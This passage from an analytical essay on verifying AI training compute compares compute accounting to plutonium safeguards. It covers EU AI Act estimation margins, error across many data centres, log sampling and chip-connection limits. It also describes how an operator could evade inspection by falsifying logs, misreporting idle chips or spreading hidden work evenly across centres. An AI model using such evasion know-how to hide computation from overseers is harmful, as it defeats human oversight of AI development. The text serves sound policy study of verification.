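Some developers already have to estimate their computation, because their duties under the EU's AI Act depend on how much they used to train a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they can use the hardware formula above or calculate the operations from the model's design. The error should be, in the developer's best judgement, no more than 30% of the reported estimate. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate before training ends. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

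A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the true figure could be on either side of the EU's threshold. A 30% error may be acceptable for a single model, but 30% of the computation at the example data centre is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 40 times the threshold.

The Commission's compute estimates depend on the utilization it assumes. In one of its examples, a model used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, and the Commission assumes 50% utilization, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 40% would give 5.3 × 10^23. The two figures are within the permitted margin of each other.

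The guidelines also leave out computation that an inspector would have to include. Developers need not count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a larger model from which the new one learns, although a developer who generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Even if every developer reported its training exactly, the reports would therefore add up to less computation than the chips had performed. In the example, experiments and tests alone came to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could close a balance with these reports only if developers also declared everything that the EU lets them omit.

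### Adding up many data centres

A large state would have many data centres, and the error in its national total depends on how much of each centre's error is common to all of them. In the next table, each centre is like the one in the example and has an error of 5%. In the last column, that 5% is made up of a 3% error shared by all the centres and a 4% error independent at each one, combined in quadrature.

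| Data centres | Total (10^26 FLOP) | Reliably detected, all error shared (10^26 FLOP) | Reliably detected, all error independent (10^26 FLOP) | Reliably detected, mixed error (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 315 | 52 | 10 | 32 |
| 100 | 1,261 | 208 | 21 | 126 |

With 100 data centres, the smallest hidden use that inspectors can reliably detect is 100 times as large as with one if the centres share the whole error, but only ten times as large if their errors are independent. In the mixed case, the shared 3% error accounts for almost all of the uncertainty with 100 centres, just as a shared calibration error does after a few dozen batches of plutonium.

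Errors are likely to be shared across sites if inspectors use the same method everywhere. A wrong figure for a popular chip's energy per operation would affect the estimate for every centre that uses the chip, and so would an underestimate of the best possible utilization. Faults in individual meters are more likely to be independent. Inspectors could make more of the error independent by calibrating their estimates separately at each site or using different methods at different sites.

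If all the hidden work takes place in one data centre, that centre's own balance will reveal it better than the national total. With 25 centres, inspectors could reliably detect about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at one of them, even after allowing for false alarms from testing each centre separately. These separate tests would make it harder to catch an operator who spread the work evenly over all the centres, for the same reason that weekly balances miss a slow removal of plutonium.

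### Why the plutonium comparison holds

The main similarity is that the amount that matters stays fixed while the total grows. A significant quantity of 8 kg is 0.1% of a year's plutonium at Rokkasho at full capacity. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is 0.8% of a year's work at the example data centre and 0.03% of a year's work at 25 such centres. In both cases, an inspector whose percentage error stays the same will miss larger amounts as the industry grows.

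Governments could raise a computation threshold as the total grows, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not depend on the size of a reprocessing plant. But they may be slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, but that the Commission had not committed to an update. And if training runs below a higher threshold were still dangerous, raising it would make the accounting easier but could let those runs go uncounted.

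### Where computation is easier to check

A computer can record exactly which programs it ran, but no such record exists for the mass of plutonium in a tank. If inspectors could trust the computer's log, they could calculate the number of operations from the programs without estimating utilization or energy. Baker and colleagues expect that security features inside the chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error of any method they consider. But these features still have unsolved security problems, including the risk that a supplier has built in a secret weakness, and states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

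Inspectors could also test a log by repeating a random sample of the work. The example data centre's log would cover 36.5 million chip-days a year. To hide 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, the operator would have to falsify about 290,000 of them, or 0.8%. If inspectors repeated about 380 randomly chosen chip-days, the sampling formula used for plutonium cans gives a 95% chance that at least one would be false. Repeating them would take one chip about a year, and the result does not depend on the accuracy of power measurements.

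The calculation assumes that the operator hands over the log before learning which entries inspectors will check, and that repeating a computation always exposes a false entry. In practice, each chip in a large training run depends on results from the others, so inspectors could not repeat one chip's share alone and would have to do more work. Even when the operator is honest, a repeat can give a slightly different answer if the chips add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues list ways to make the computations of trained models exactly repeatable.

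The larger obstacle is finding somewhere to do the repeats. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's code and data, but acknowledge it would be hard to set up. They also warn that most of the verification methods they discuss need years of research before anyone can use them.

Large training runs also leave other evidence, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Inspectors may be able to prevent this exchange without measuring any computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training across groups.

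Connection limits would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication. They would also do little against hidden use of a finished model, because separate groups of chips can answer questions independently. Employees are another source of evidence, since a large AI project tends to involve hundreds of them and any one might report a violation.

### Where computation is harder to check

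Computation leaves no stock that inspectors can measure again later. Workers at the Japanese fuel plant eventually opened the gloveboxes and recovered most of the missing plutonium. Inspectors who find an unexplained 10^26 FLOP at the end of a year cannot recover the operations. They can look for the trained model, but someone can copy it elsewhere and delete the original, and its size alone does not show how long the training took.

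The surviving evidence consists of logs, sensor readings and saved data. If the sensors at the example data centre failed for a month, the chips could perform about 10^26 FLOP, and repairing the sensors would not show what the chips had done. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could keep users' data for perhaps only a few days. This would protect privacy by reducing the risk of leaks, but it would also prevent inspectors from repeating the computations on that data at the end of the year, so they would have to check samples continually.

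Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors who find ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely and, in an extreme case, demand that the operator switch off its chips. Switching them off would stop a forbidden training run still in progress, but it would not explain a past discrepancy.

Inspectors also have to verify capacity that the operator says it did not use. Unlike an unused tank at a plutonium plant, which contains nothing to steal, an idle chip can start work at any time. At 40% utilization, the example data centre leaves 60% of its peak capacity unused, or about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP a year. No real operator could use all of it, but even a small part would matter. If the operator falsely reported 5% of its chips as broken or idle, those 5,000 chips could perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year. Inspectors can use a meter to confirm that a chip is switched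 off, but they would find it much harder to confirm that a chip drawing power is working as slowly as the operator claims.

If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer three years from now would need only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to do what takes 10^25 today. If the data centre's total also grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the computation needed would fall from 0.8% of the total to 0.002%. Inspectors could then detect it reliably from the total only if their measurement error were at most 0.0006%, compared with a limit of 0.24% today.
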